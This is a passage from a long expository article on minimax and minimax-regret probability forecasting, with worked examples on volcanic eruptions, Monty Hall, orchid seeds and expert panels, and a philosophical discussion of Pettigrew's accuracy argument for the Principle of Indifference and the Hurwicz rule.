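| Its log loss | 0.484 | 1.318 | 2.152 | 0.901 |
| Brier forecast | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 | |
| Its Brier loss | 0.292 | 0.792 | 1.292 | 0.542 |

Knowing the average lowers the guaranteed loss under both rules, from the uniform forecast's 1.099 for log loss and 0.667 for Brier loss.

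A mean closer to 0 or 2 can push one of the Brier probabilities to zero. Grünwald and Dawid work through an example equivalent to a ferry with a mean of 0.2 cancellations. The straight line for Brier loss would then give two cancellations a negative probability, so the minimax forecast sets that probability to zero and becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0). The forecaster is wrong to rule out two cancellations, since the distribution (0.9, 0, 0.1) also has a mean of 0.2. But the expected Brier loss under that distribution is 0.24, below the guaranteed 0.32, so the mistake doesn't affect the worst case. Under log loss the forecast is about (0.826, 0.147, 0.026), with every probability above zero because giving a possible outcome zero probability would risk an infinite loss.

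### When the range is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the true probability is in the set. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies the same approach to machine-learning classifiers, and its bound on the expected loss has the same condition.

Suppose both of the volcanologist's models leave out rising magma, and the chance of an eruption is 0.9. Reporting 0.30 guaranteed an expected Brier loss of at most 0.21 only if the probability was within the range. At 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.45. Reporting 0.50 would have given an expected loss of 0.25.

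| Assumed range | Report | Guaranteed Brier loss | Expected Brier loss if the chance is 0.9 | Guaranteed log loss | Expected log loss if the chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.611 | 1.119 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.813 | 0.199 | 2.701 |

A narrower range gives a better guarantee but a larger loss if the range is badly wrong, while small errors in the range matter much less. With a report of 0.30, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 + 0.4p, where p is the true chance. This is less than 0.25, the expected loss from reporting 0.50, until p passes 0.40. If the true chance were 0.35, just outside the range, the volcanologist would still do better with 0.30 than with 0.50.

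The volcanologist could widen the range to include 0.9, but it would then also include 0.5, and the models would make no difference to the forecast. A compromise is to place 90% confidence in the original range and assume nothing about the chance otherwise. The overall chance then lies between 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.37. The report rises to 0.37 and the guaranteed Brier loss to 0.233, while the expected loss at a true chance of 0.9 falls to 0.371. But the 90% is itself a prior, and a forecaster who couldn't choose between the models may have no better grounds for that number.

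Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, acknowledge the objection that real sets of probabilities lack sharp boundaries. They reply that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, as in puzzles whose rules fix exactly which probabilities are possible. No such rules fix the volcanologist's 30%, and because it is the only number in the range that affects the forecast, any error in it carries over to the forecast.

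### Conflict with conditioning

The standard way to learn from evidence is conditioning. Someone who learns that an event has occurred drops the outcomes in which it did not and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld examined when maximizing Shannon entropy gives the same answer. The two methods agree if the forecaster starts with a uniform distribution and the evidence only fixes the probability of some events at 0 or 1. For example, someone who learns that a die landed on an even number gives one third to each of 2, 4 and 6 by either method.

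Building on work by Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony, Seidenfeld showed that the agreement does not extend to more general evidence. In the ferry example, a forecaster scored by log loss gives one third to exactly one cancellation before learning the average number of cancellations. This falls to 0.268 if the average turns out to be 0.5 or 1.5, and it falls for every other average except 1. The forecaster can therefore be sure in advance that their credence will either fall or stay the same. Anyone who updates by conditioning must have a current credence equal to the average of the credences they expect to have later. A forecaster who conditions could therefore follow this pattern only if they were already certain that the average was exactly 1.

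Grünwald and Dawid say that gamma-minimax, like every minimax approach, has problems of its own. They warn that their theorem doesn't remove the conflict with Bayesian updating, which carries over to their generalized entropies, and they quote a referee's remark that they had "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality". Williamson (2011) defends a maximum-entropy view of rational belief and argues that such differences from conditioning should not count against it.

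Conditioning every member of the set separately and then applying the minimax rule again doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two thirds of patients with a disease recover, and a hospital introduces a blood test whose connection with recovery nobody has studied. Before the result, a worst-case forecaster gives a patient a 2/3 chance of recovery, with an expected Brier loss of 0.222. The chance of recovery among patients who test positive could be anything from 0 to 1, so the forecaster switches to 0.5 after a positive result, and does the same after a negative one. The forecaster therefore knows before the test that either result will make them abandon 2/3 and raise their expected loss to 0.25.

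Grünwald and Halpern give an example with this structure and attribute the reversal to a change of game. If the opponent chooses the joint distribution of test results and recoveries before the result is known, the best plan is to ignore the test. If the opponent chooses after seeing the result, the best forecast is 0.5. They conclude that the forecaster has to decide which opponent to guard against. In the hospital, the relation between the test and recovery exists before any patient takes the test, which is a reason to prefer the first game and keep reporting 2/3.

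### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall problem, the forecaster should neither ignore the evidence nor condition on it in the obvious way. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, say door 3, to reveal a goat. Dropping door 3 and rescaling gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

The correct probability depends on the host's habits. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, the host can open door 2 or door 3, and opens door 3 with probability α. Once door 3 is open, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is α/(1 + α), which ranges from 0 to 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. A contestant who applies the interval rule to this range reports 1/2.

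A contestant who plans before any door opens does better than one who waits. The planner gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 whichever door the host opens. The expected Brier loss on whether the car is behind door 1 is then 0.222 for every value of α, compared with 0.25 for reporting 1/2. If the host always opens door 3 when possible (α = 1), the chance that the car is behind door 1 is 1/2 when door 3 opens but 0 when door 2 opens. The contestant who waits guards against α = 1 after seeing door 3 open and against α = 0 after seeing door 2 open, although α cannot have both values.

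In *Robust Probability Updating*, Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) develop this kind of planning into a general method for evidence that narrows down the outcomes. For Monty Hall, it gives the usual textbook answer under both log loss and Brier loss, with 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other closed door. They attribute the mistake to conditioning only on where the car could be and ignoring how the host chooses what to reveal, rather than to conditioning itself. Someone who knew α could condition correctly, and the worst-case answer is the same as conditioning with α = 1/2.

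Another example uses a fair die. Someone sees the result and truthfully announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After hearing "1 to 4", a forecaster who rescales the original probabilities gives each of the four numbers 1/4. The forecast that minimizes worst-case expected log loss instead gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 could also have led to the other announcement. Log loss and Brier loss can lead to different updates in games very similar to Monty Hall, so a forecaster guarding against the worst case may need to know the scoring rule before updating.

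## Worst-case loss, worst-case regret and learning from data

Suppose the Europa scientist's forecast will receive a Brier score, and their laboratory will also get a bonus worth 0.6 on the same scale if the sample contains cells. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so a scientist with a definite credence has no reason to change their report. But a scientist who minimizes worst-case loss will lower their report from 0.5 to 0.2.

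Let c be an extra loss that applies only if the event happens, so the bonus corresponds to c = −0.6. The loss is (1 − q)² + c if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. These are equal when 1 − 2q + c = 0, so for any c between −1 and 1 the minimax credence is (1 + c)/2. At 0.2 the scientist loses 0.04 whatever happens. Reporting 0.5 would give a loss of −0.35 if there are cells and 0.25 if there are none. Because the bonus already reduces the loss if there are cells, the scientist reports a lower credence to limit the loss if there are none.

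Here the forecaster's stake in the event shifts the minimax credence, as constants inside a scoring rule also can. With a suitable stake, any number from 0 to 1 can be the minimax credence. Two scientists who know equally little about Europa would give different forecasts if their employers gave them different stakes in the answer. That may be sensible hedging, but it makes the forecasts useless to anyone who wants to know about Europa.

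Minimizing worst-case regret avoids the problem. Regret is a report's expected loss minus the entropy H(p), where p is the true chance. The bonus contributes −0.6p to both, so it cancels. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) relies on the same cancellation. A decision problem determines its matching proper rule only up to a term that does not depend on the forecast, and that term cancels in the regret. For Brier loss, regret is (q − p)². For log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

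When the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the scientist's worst-case Brier regret for a report q is the larger of q² and (1 − q)², so they minimize it by reporting 0.5, with or without the bonus. A built-in baseline of 0.1 changes the report that minimizes worst-case loss, but the report that minimizes worst-case regret is still 0.5. The report still depends on which strictly proper rule is used. Under the 1/e rule, it is 0.368 whether the scientist minimizes worst-case loss or worst-case regret.

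*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as the shortfall from a benchmark, the best choice available in the true state of nature. Here the state is the chance p. If the state were the outcome itself, the benchmark would be a perfect forecast of 0 or 1, and the regret would be the Brier loss. A forecaster who uses regret over a range of chances must therefore think there is a true chance that someone could in principle know. This is easy to accept for a coin but harder for a single volcanic eruption.

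### Regret over a range

The volcanologist whose models give a chance of eruption between 0.02 and 0.30 minimizes worst-case expected loss by reporting 0.30. Minimizing worst-case regret requires reporting a different probability.

The regret of q at p is the vertical gap, at p, between the curve and the tangent drawn at q. The gap widens with distance from q, so it is largest at one end of the range. Moving q towards either end widens the gap at the other, so the best report makes the two gaps equal. This happens when the tangent is parallel to the straight line joining the curve's heights at 0.02 and 0.30:

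H′(q) = (H(0.30) − H(0.02)) / 0.28.

For Brier loss, the heights are 0.21 and 0.0196, and the line's slope is 0.68. The curve's slope at q is 1 − 2q, which equals 0.68 at q = 0.16, the midpoint. For log loss, the heights are 0.611 and 0.098, and the line's slope is 1.832. The curve's slope at q is ln((1 − q)/q), which equals 1.832 when (1 − q)/q = 6.24, so q is about 0.138.

| Report | Worst expected Brier loss | Worst Brier regret | Worst log regret |
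|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.078 | 0.276 |
| 0.16 | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 0.138 | 0.236 | 0.026 | 0.087 |

Log loss gives the lower answer because it penalizes the difference between 0.02 and 0.16 more heavily than Brier loss does. Both regret answers depend on both ends of the range, so a survey that raised the lower end to 0.29 would move the Brier-regret report from 0.16 to 0.295.

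The lower reports give less protection if the range is wrong. If the chance of an eruption is really 0.9, a report of 0.16 has an expected Brier loss of 0.638, compared with 0.45 for a report of 0.30.

Decision theorists also object to regret more generally, because adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse the choice between two others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces this objection to Leonard Savage's original 1951 paper. Suppose a questionnaire lets the Europa scientist answer only 0.4 or 0.5. Relative to the better of the two answers, 0.4 has a regret of 0.11 if there are cells, and 0.5 has a regret of 0.09 if there are none, so the scientist picks 0.5. If the questionnaire also offers 0, that becomes the best answer when there are no cells. This raises the worst regret of 0.5 to 0.25, but that of 0.4 to only 0.16. The scientist therefore switches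 to 0.4, even though they would never choose 0, which has a worst regret of 0.75.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) discusses this property and concludes that it is not a good reason to reject minimax regret. The objection is also weaker than usual in probability forecasting. When forecasters can report any number from 0 to 1, the benchmark is always the true chance, and no other option can be added.

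### The redundancy-capacity theorem

To maximize the forecaster's loss, Nature can choose the single chance with the highest entropy H. To maximize regret, it has to randomize, because a forecaster who worked out a fixed chance would report it and have no regret. If Nature draws the chance p from a prior w with mean p̄, the forecaster's best reply is p̄, and the expected regret is H(p̄) minus the average of H(p) under w.

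For log loss, this difference is the mutual information between the chance and the outcome, which is the amount by which learning the chance would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome, on average. The redundancy-capacity theorem equates its largest value with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over q of max over p of KL(p, q) = max over w of [H(p̄) − average of H(p)],

where KL(p, q) is the log regret of reporting q when the chance is p. The name comes from coding. Redundancy is the extra message length that results from designing a code for the wrong probabilities, and capacity is the most information a noisy channel can carry. Here the channel's input is the chance and its output is the outcome.

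Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, prove a version for forecasters who have already seen data. The main steps also work without data:

1. The worst regret of any report is at least its average regret under any prior w, and that average is at least the bracket in the formula. So no report can guarantee less than the maximum of the bracket.
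2. Take the prior that reaches the maximum, and report its mean. If some chance gave this report a regret above the maximum, moving a little of the prior's weight to that chance would increase the bracket, which is impossible.

For the volcanologist, the maximizing prior puts 58% of its weight on 0.02 and 42% on 0.30. Its mean is 0.138 and its mutual information is 0.087, as in the table. Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other loss functions. Under Brier loss, the bracket is the variance of the chance, which is largest when the prior puts half its weight on each end. The mean is then 0.16 and the variance is 0.0196.

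### Forecasting after ten trials

Regret becomes essential once there are data. Suppose a botanist has sown ten seeds of an orchid that nobody has grown before, and none has germinated. The botanist wants the probability that an eleventh seed will germinate, and assumes that each seed germinates independently with the same unknown chance θ.

If the botanist chooses a forecasting rule in advance to minimize worst-case expected Brier loss, the rule will always report 0.5, whatever happens to the seeds. At θ = 0.5, any rule that ever reports anything else has an expected loss above 0.25, while always reporting 0.5 gives exactly 0.25 for every θ. The botanist would still report 0.5 after a thousand failures in a thousand trials. Economists who study the choice of medical treatments have found the same problem. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023)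 finds that maximizing worst-case welfare typically leads to "no-data rules", and *Econometrics For Decision Making* quotes Savage's description of the criterion as "ultrapessimistic".

For regret, the botanist needs a rule that turns X successes in n trials into a forecast. The raw frequency, X/n, is zero after ten failures and no successes, and under log loss the penalty for that forecast is infinite if the next trial succeeds. The usual remedy is to add an equal number, a, of imaginary successes and failures, which gives (X + a)/(n + 2a). A Bayesian makes the same forecast if their prior for θ is a beta prior with density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(a−1).

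Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, found the best rule for squared error. Their problem was to estimate θ, but the expected squared error of an estimate is also its expected Brier regret as a forecast for the next trial. The derivation follows lecture notes by Hoff (2013), *Minimax estimation*. The expected squared error is the variance of the forecast plus the square of its bias, which comes to

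[a² + (n − 4a²) θ(1 − θ)] / (n + 2a)².

Setting a = √n/2 removes θ from the formula. The rule becomes (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every θ. Every other rule has a higher worst-case regret. The proof is the same as for the equal-loss theorem, with regret in place of loss and the beta prior as the weights.

Laplace's rule of succession uses a = 1, which gives (X + 1)/(n + 2) and corresponds to a uniform prior for θ. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule uses a = ½, which gives (X + ½)/(n + 1). The table compares the rules after ten trials, with regrets averaged over all possible results of the trials.

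| Rule | Forecast after no successes | Brier regret if θ = 0 | If θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges–Lehmann | 0.120 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Laplace | 0.083 | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0174 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 0.045 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0207 |
| Raw frequency | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0250 |

The Hodges–Lehmann rule has the smallest worst-case error, but it is the least accurate of the four rules if orchid seeds rarely germinate. Which rule is minimax also depends on how error is measured. Hoff notes that dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ), which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, makes the raw frequency minimax. The botanist's forecast would then fall from 0.120 to zero.

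### The Jeffreys prior

The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule comes from a prior with density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is highest near 0 and 1. This prior is a Jeffreys prior, meaning that its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well data can distinguish between neighbouring values of θ. One trial has a Fisher information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so it is easier to tell a chance of 0.01 from 0.02 than 0.50 from 0.51.

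The redundancy-capacity theorem explains why this prior matters. Suppose the botanist forecasts every seed in a long series and adds up the log losses. The least favourable prior is then the one that makes the whole series most informative about θ. Grünwald and Dawid explain that this prior usually puts all its weight on a few separate values but converges to the Jeffreys prior as the series gets longer. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) gives the minimax total for a yes/no series as ½ ln n plus a bounded amount, which the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule achieves.

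If the seeds can never germinate, ten forecasts by the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule have a total log loss of 1.74, compared with 2.40 for Laplace's rule. Over n seeds, Laplace's total is ln(n + 1), which grows about twice as fast as the minimax total. If θ is 0.5, Laplace's rule does better, but its total lead over a long series is only about 0.45.

The Jeffreys prior is not quite minimax even for long series. *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret* attributes this to its poor performance near the boundary. The total regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is about 0.85 higher at θ = 0 than well inside the range, however long the series. Slightly modified priors remove this excess, and *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) constructs mixtures with such priors.

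The best number of imaginary observations also changes if only one forecast counts. For a single log-loss forecast after n trials, *Asymptotically minimax Bayesian predictive densities for multinomial models* (2011) gives a = 1 + 1/√6, or about 1.41, which would make the botanist's forecast 0.110. This value can be right only for chances that are not close to 0 or 1. If the seeds can never germinate, the regret from adding 1.41 is about 1.41/n, while the smallest worst-case regret over all chances is close to 1/(2n).

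### A prior that depends on the plan

Bayesian statisticians object that the Hodges–Lehmann rule corresponds to a different prior for each sample size. A botanist who plans to sow ten seeds adds 1.58 imaginary successes and 1.58 imaginary failures, while one who plans to sow a thousand adds 15.8 of each. The seeds are the same, so a prior that described the botanist's beliefs about them would not depend on how many the botanist plans to sow.

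The difference can be large. Suppose the botanist planned a thousand seeds, but a frost ended the experiment after ten, none of which had germinated. Under the prior for a thousand seeds, the forecast probability that the next seed germinates is 15.8/41.6, or 0.380. Under the prior for ten seeds, it is 0.120.

No single prior gives the Hodges–Lehmann forecasts for every n, even though, as Hoff points out, the least favourable prior is not unique. The forecasts for a given n determine the prior's mean and variance, and the variance must be 1/(4(1 + √n)), which falls from 0.125 for one trial to 0.060 for ten.

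The botanist could reply that the prior was only a set of weights in a proof, not a belief, and that after the frost they should use the rule for ten trials. If the frost had nothing to do with the seeds, that rule's guarantee still holds. But if the botanist recalculates this way after every seed, their forecasts imply a probability of 0.078 for the sequence success, success, failure and 0.0625 for success, failure, success, even though they assume that order makes no difference. The reply therefore works for someone who wants a guarantee for one forecast at the end of an experiment, but not for someone who wants a credence to carry from one observation to the next.

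Log loss has a milder form of the problem. Suppose the botanist measures total regret against the best constant forecast in hindsight, and guards against the worst possible sequence of results. The minimax strategy gives each sequence a probability proportional to its probability under the constant forecast that fits it best. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) notes that the proof relies on this strategy having the same regret for every sequence. After one failure, the strategy gives success on the second trial a probability of 0.2 if the series ends there and 0.205 if a third trial will follow.

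*Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) examines when the minimax strategy does not depend on the planned length of the sequence. Among the standard one-parameter families of distributions it covers, this holds for essentially only three, which include the normal and gamma families but not yes/no trials. For those three, the minimax strategy is Bayesian with the Jeffreys prior. For yes/no trials, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is a good compromise because it uses the same prior for every length and its total regret exceeds the minimum by at most a constant.

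### How quickly the rules agree

As the number of observations n grows, the Laplace and Krichevsky–Trofimov forecasts approach the raw frequency f at a rate of 1/n. The Hodges–Lehmann forecast differs from f by (½ − f)/(1 + √n), so it approaches f at the slower rate of 1/√n.

| Trials, all failures | Hodges–Lehmann | Laplace | Krichevsky–Trofimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
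| 100 | 0.045 | 0.0098 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

After n failures in a row, the Hodges–Lehmann forecast equals the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecast after √n failures. The slow rate also matters for less extreme data. If 1,000 seeds in 10,000 germinate, Laplace's rule gives 0.1001 and the Hodges–Lehmann rule gives 0.104. The minimax adjustment to the raw frequency is therefore about 0.004, which is larger than the standard error of 0.003. The Hodges–Lehmann rule has lower regret than the raw frequency when θ is close to one half. With ten trials, this range runs from about 0.18 to 0.82, but with 10,000 trials it narrows to 0.43 to 0.57.

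The choice between Laplace and Krichevsky–Trofimov soon stops mattering unless θ is near 0 or 1. Bondaschi and Gastpar consider a forecaster who sees n batches of yes/no trials and then forecasts another batch of the same size. They show that when the batches are large, no rule can have a worst-case log regret below about ½ ln(1 + 1/n). Every rule that adds between ½ and 1 to each count achieves this regret when θ is away from 0 and 1.

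Near 0 or 1, the best forecast depends on how sure the forecaster wants to be of keeping regret low. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) bounds the expected log regret of Laplace's rule, and for yes/no trials the bound is ln(1 + 1/(n + 1)). After ten trials this is 0.087, which is exactly the regret if the seeds can never germinate. But expected regret is an average over possible samples, and it can be low even if there is a small probability of a very misleading sample. Mourtada therefore also found the best possible rate for the regret that a forecaster can guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Forecasters can achieve this rate by adding to each count the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ) divided by the number of possible outcomes. With δ = 0.001, the botanist would add 3.45 to each count and report 0.204. That number is only an illustration, because the theory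 fixes the rate only up to a constant factor, but more cautious forecasters have to stay closer to one half. Van der Hoeven and colleagues independently came within a very slowly growing factor of the same rate.

### Evidence of unknown quality

The botanist knew how the seeds related to θ. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a forecaster who does not know how reliable the evidence is. Suppose an art dealer starts with a credence of 0.5 that a painting is genuine and consults n experts. The experts judge independently, and each is right with the same unknown probability, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1. (The credence of 0.5 is an assumption of the model, so the method is no help to someone who also lacks a prior for the painting.)

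A dealer who minimized worst-case loss would assume that the experts were guessing, and ignore them. Che and colleagues instead minimize worst-case regret relative to someone who knows how accurate the experts are. If a single expert calls the painting genuine, someone who knew that expert's accuracy could have any credence from 0.5 to 1, and under Brier loss the dealer reports 0.75. With two experts, Nature's best strategy is to make them useless with probability 0.586 and infallible with probability 0.414. The dealer then reports about 0.79 if both call the painting genuine, and 0.5 if they disagree.

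Adding experts does not reduce the dealer's worst-case regret to zero. For n experts, Nature can choose an accuracy that exceeds 0.5 by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the combined evidence remains inconclusive however large n is. Che and colleagues prove that this rate is the same for any strictly proper rule that meets their conditions. The result depends on the dealer choosing a rule before hearing the experts. If Nature could pick the accuracy after the experts had spoken, the number of experts would make no difference.

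Nature's strategy requires the experts to become less accurate as their number grows. If their accuracy is fixed at any level above 0.5, the dealer eventually learns whether the painting is genuine, but the error with n experts shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n), for some constant C, instead of exponentially in n. Consulting four times as many experts therefore doubles the exponent for the dealer, but would quadruple it for someone who knew their accuracy.

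## Is the minimax credence the rational one to hold?

A forecaster can report 0.5 to limit a penalty without believing that the event is as likely as not. In his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew claimed that someone with no evidence should hold, not just report, the credence with the smallest worst-case inaccuracy. This was part of a larger project to support four norms with a single kind of argument, according to the abstract of one of his talks, *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (UC Irvine, 2015). The norms are that credences should obey the probability axioms, match known chances, change by conditioning on new evidence, and divide equally over the possibilities when there is no evidence.

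His argument for the last of these, the Principle of Indifference, has three premises:

1. Accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value, so one credence is better than another only if it is closer to the truth.
2. The right measure of inaccuracy is a strictly proper scoring rule that treats all possibilities alike.
3. Without evidence, a credence is irrational if another has a lower worst-case inaccuracy.

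By the equal-loss theorem, the uniform credence has a lower worst-case inaccuracy than any other, so the conclusion follows from the premises. Critics have questioned all three premises.

### Accuracy and other epistemic values

Some philosophers think credences should fit the evidence as well as be accurate, and these two aims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example based on work by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have a lower total Brier loss whichever way the coin lands (0.405 instead of 0.45 for heads, and 0.605 instead of 0.65 for tails). But neither this pair nor any other that is certain to do better matches the known chance of heads.

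The Europa scientist doesn't face this conflict, because they know of no chance that their credence should match. Someone who values both accuracy and fit with the evidence could still say that accuracy decides when there is no evidence. Simplicity is a more serious rival to accuracy, since a person who values it has a reason to favour simpler hypotheses before any evidence arrives. Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, lists simplicity, knowledge and explanatory power among the virtues that his approach still has to accommodate or reject.

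Caring only about accuracy can also require strange credences. Suppose a mind reader will make a proposition true for anyone whose credence is 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation. For everyone else, the mind reader will make it false if their credence in it is above 0.5, and true otherwise. Credences of 0.8 and 0.1 have a total Brier loss of 0.05, while every alternative loses at least 0.25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew and James Joyce both accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only rational credences in this case. The example works only because the credences affect the facts, which they can't do for a question such as whether there are cells on Europa.

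### Which measure of inaccuracy

In his book, Pettigrew accepts only Brier loss. He explains that he narrowed the choice because of an objection Aaron Bronfman raised to accuracy arguments for the probability axioms. If several measures are legitimate, an improvement under one may not be an improvement under another. For someone with credences of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, no alternative is certain to do better under both a log rule and the spherical rule (another strictly proper rule). Pettigrew therefore added the condition that the distance between two sets of credences must be the same in both directions, which leaves only Brier loss.

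Another critic, Kotzen, wondered how such a measure could count as a distance. The squared distance from credence 0 to credence 1 is 1, but the steps from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 add to only 0.5, so a detour is shorter than the direct route. Pettigrew replies that these distances involve different points of view. The squared distance from p to q is the extra loss that someone with credence p expects from adopting q. He compares this to singers judging each other. Khaled may expect Lori to be slightly worse than him, and Lori may expect Maura to be slightly worse than her, while Khaled expects Maura to be much worse than him.

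The argument for indifference works with any strictly proper rule that treats the possibilities alike, not just Brier loss. All such rules have the same minimax credence, so their differences over other credences don't matter. But the argument requires excluding asymmetric rules such as the 1/e rule, under which a person without evidence should have a credence of 0.368 in a single proposition.

Babic's theory of epistemic risk leaves room for such rules, because the shape of a person's risk function reflects how bad they consider errors in one direction compared with errors in the other. Someone who wants no epistemic risk holds the risk-free credence, which is 0.5 under Brier loss but 0.423 under Joyce's rule. The Principle of Indifference then applies only to people who consider the two kinds of error equally bad. A defender of the principle can reply that the usual reasons for treating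 the two kinds differently are practical, as with Alice and her umbrella, and that someone who cares only about accuracy has no such reasons. This reply is plausible for the Europa question, but it relies on a sharp distinction between practical and epistemic reasons.

### Why guard against the worst case?

Pettigrew's book uses different decision rules for different norms. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017), a commentary on the book, explores how much the choice of rule matters and discusses the argument for indifference in detail. To defend the probability axioms, Pettigrew uses a dominance rule, which forbids a credence if some alternative is certain to be more accurate. To defend matching known chances, he forbids a credence if every possible chance function gives some alternative a lower expected inaccuracy. (Both rules have a further condition, that the alternative must not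 have the same flaw.)

Minimax is much more demanding, and it conflicts with the rule about chances. Suppose a coin has a known 0.9 chance of landing heads. Minimizing the worst case over the two outcomes requires a credence of 0.5 in heads, but the rule about chances requires 0.9, so no credence would be rational if both rules applied. The argument therefore works only if minimax is restricted to cases where there is no evidence, and anyone who accepts it has to explain why a different rule applies once there is some.

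Even when a person has no evidence, minimax can seem too cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bet that pays £1,000,000 if the number of stars is odd and £1 if it is even. Minimax requires a person to turn down this bet for a guaranteed £2, because it compares only the worst outcomes, £1 and £2, and ignores the possible £1,000,000.

Choosing a credence never involves as bad a trade as the bet does. In the bet, the cautious choice pays an average of £2 over the two outcomes, instead of about £500,000. With a strictly proper rule that treats the outcomes alike, the cautious choice is the uniform credence, which also has the lowest average loss over the outcomes. This makes minimax easier to accept for credences than for bets. But a simple average gives every outcome the same weight, which is close to assuming the Principle of Indifference.

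In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) rejects this degree of caution for another reason: the resulting uniform credences can make it impossible to learn from experience.

### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less cautious rule around 1950. It gives a weight of λ to the best case and 1 − λ to the worst. For losses, the score is

λ × (lowest possible loss) + (1 − λ) × (highest possible loss),

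and the forecaster picks the credences with the lowest score. Hurwicz thought of λ as a measure of optimism. Pettigrew prefers to treat it as an attitude to risk, since it concerns how much a person cares about good and bad outcomes and not which they expect. Minimax is the special case λ = 0.

Most people with a small positive λ would take the bet on the stars. The rule prefers it to a certain £2 if λ is greater than about one in a million. But someone with λ = 0.1 would still have a credence of 0.5 on a yes/no question. Pettigrew found that, for n possibilities, the rule requires the uniform credence whenever λ is at most 1/n. When λ is larger, it requires a credence of λ in one possibility and (1 − λ)/(n − 1) in each of the others.

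To see why, suppose a forecaster favours one outcome and divides the rest of their credence equally among the others. Their loss is lowest if the favoured outcome occurs and highest if any other does. Their Hurwicz score is therefore the expected loss for someone with a credence of λ in the favoured outcome and (1 − λ)/(n − 1) in each of the others. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, this expected loss is lowest when the forecaster holds those same credences. If λ is below 1/n, those credences would give the favoured outcome less than the others, so the best choice is to give every outcome equal credence.

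| λ | Two possibilities | Three possibilities | Ten possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimax) | 0.5 each | 0.333 each | 0.1 each |
| 0.25 | 0.5 each | 0.333 each | 0.25, and 0.083 for each of the others |
| 0.4 | 0.5 each | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, and 0.067 for each of the others |
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.75, and 0.028 for each of the others |

The rule does not determine which possibility should receive the highest credence. For an election with three candidates and λ = 3/4, it allows (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) and (1/8, 1/8, 3/4). Each has a Brier loss of 0.094 if the favoured candidate wins and 1.344 otherwise, while the uniform credence has a loss of 0.667 whoever wins. The rule therefore allows a forecaster who knows only the candidates' names to be 75% confident in one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

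The objection to minimax therefore weakens the Principle of Indifference less than it seems to. On a yes/no question, anyone who gives the best case no more weight than the worst should still have a credence of 0.5, so the principle fails only if rationality also allows people to give the best case more weight. It fails more easily when there are many possibilities. With 100, even a cautious λ of 0.05 is above the threshold.

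### Weighing every case

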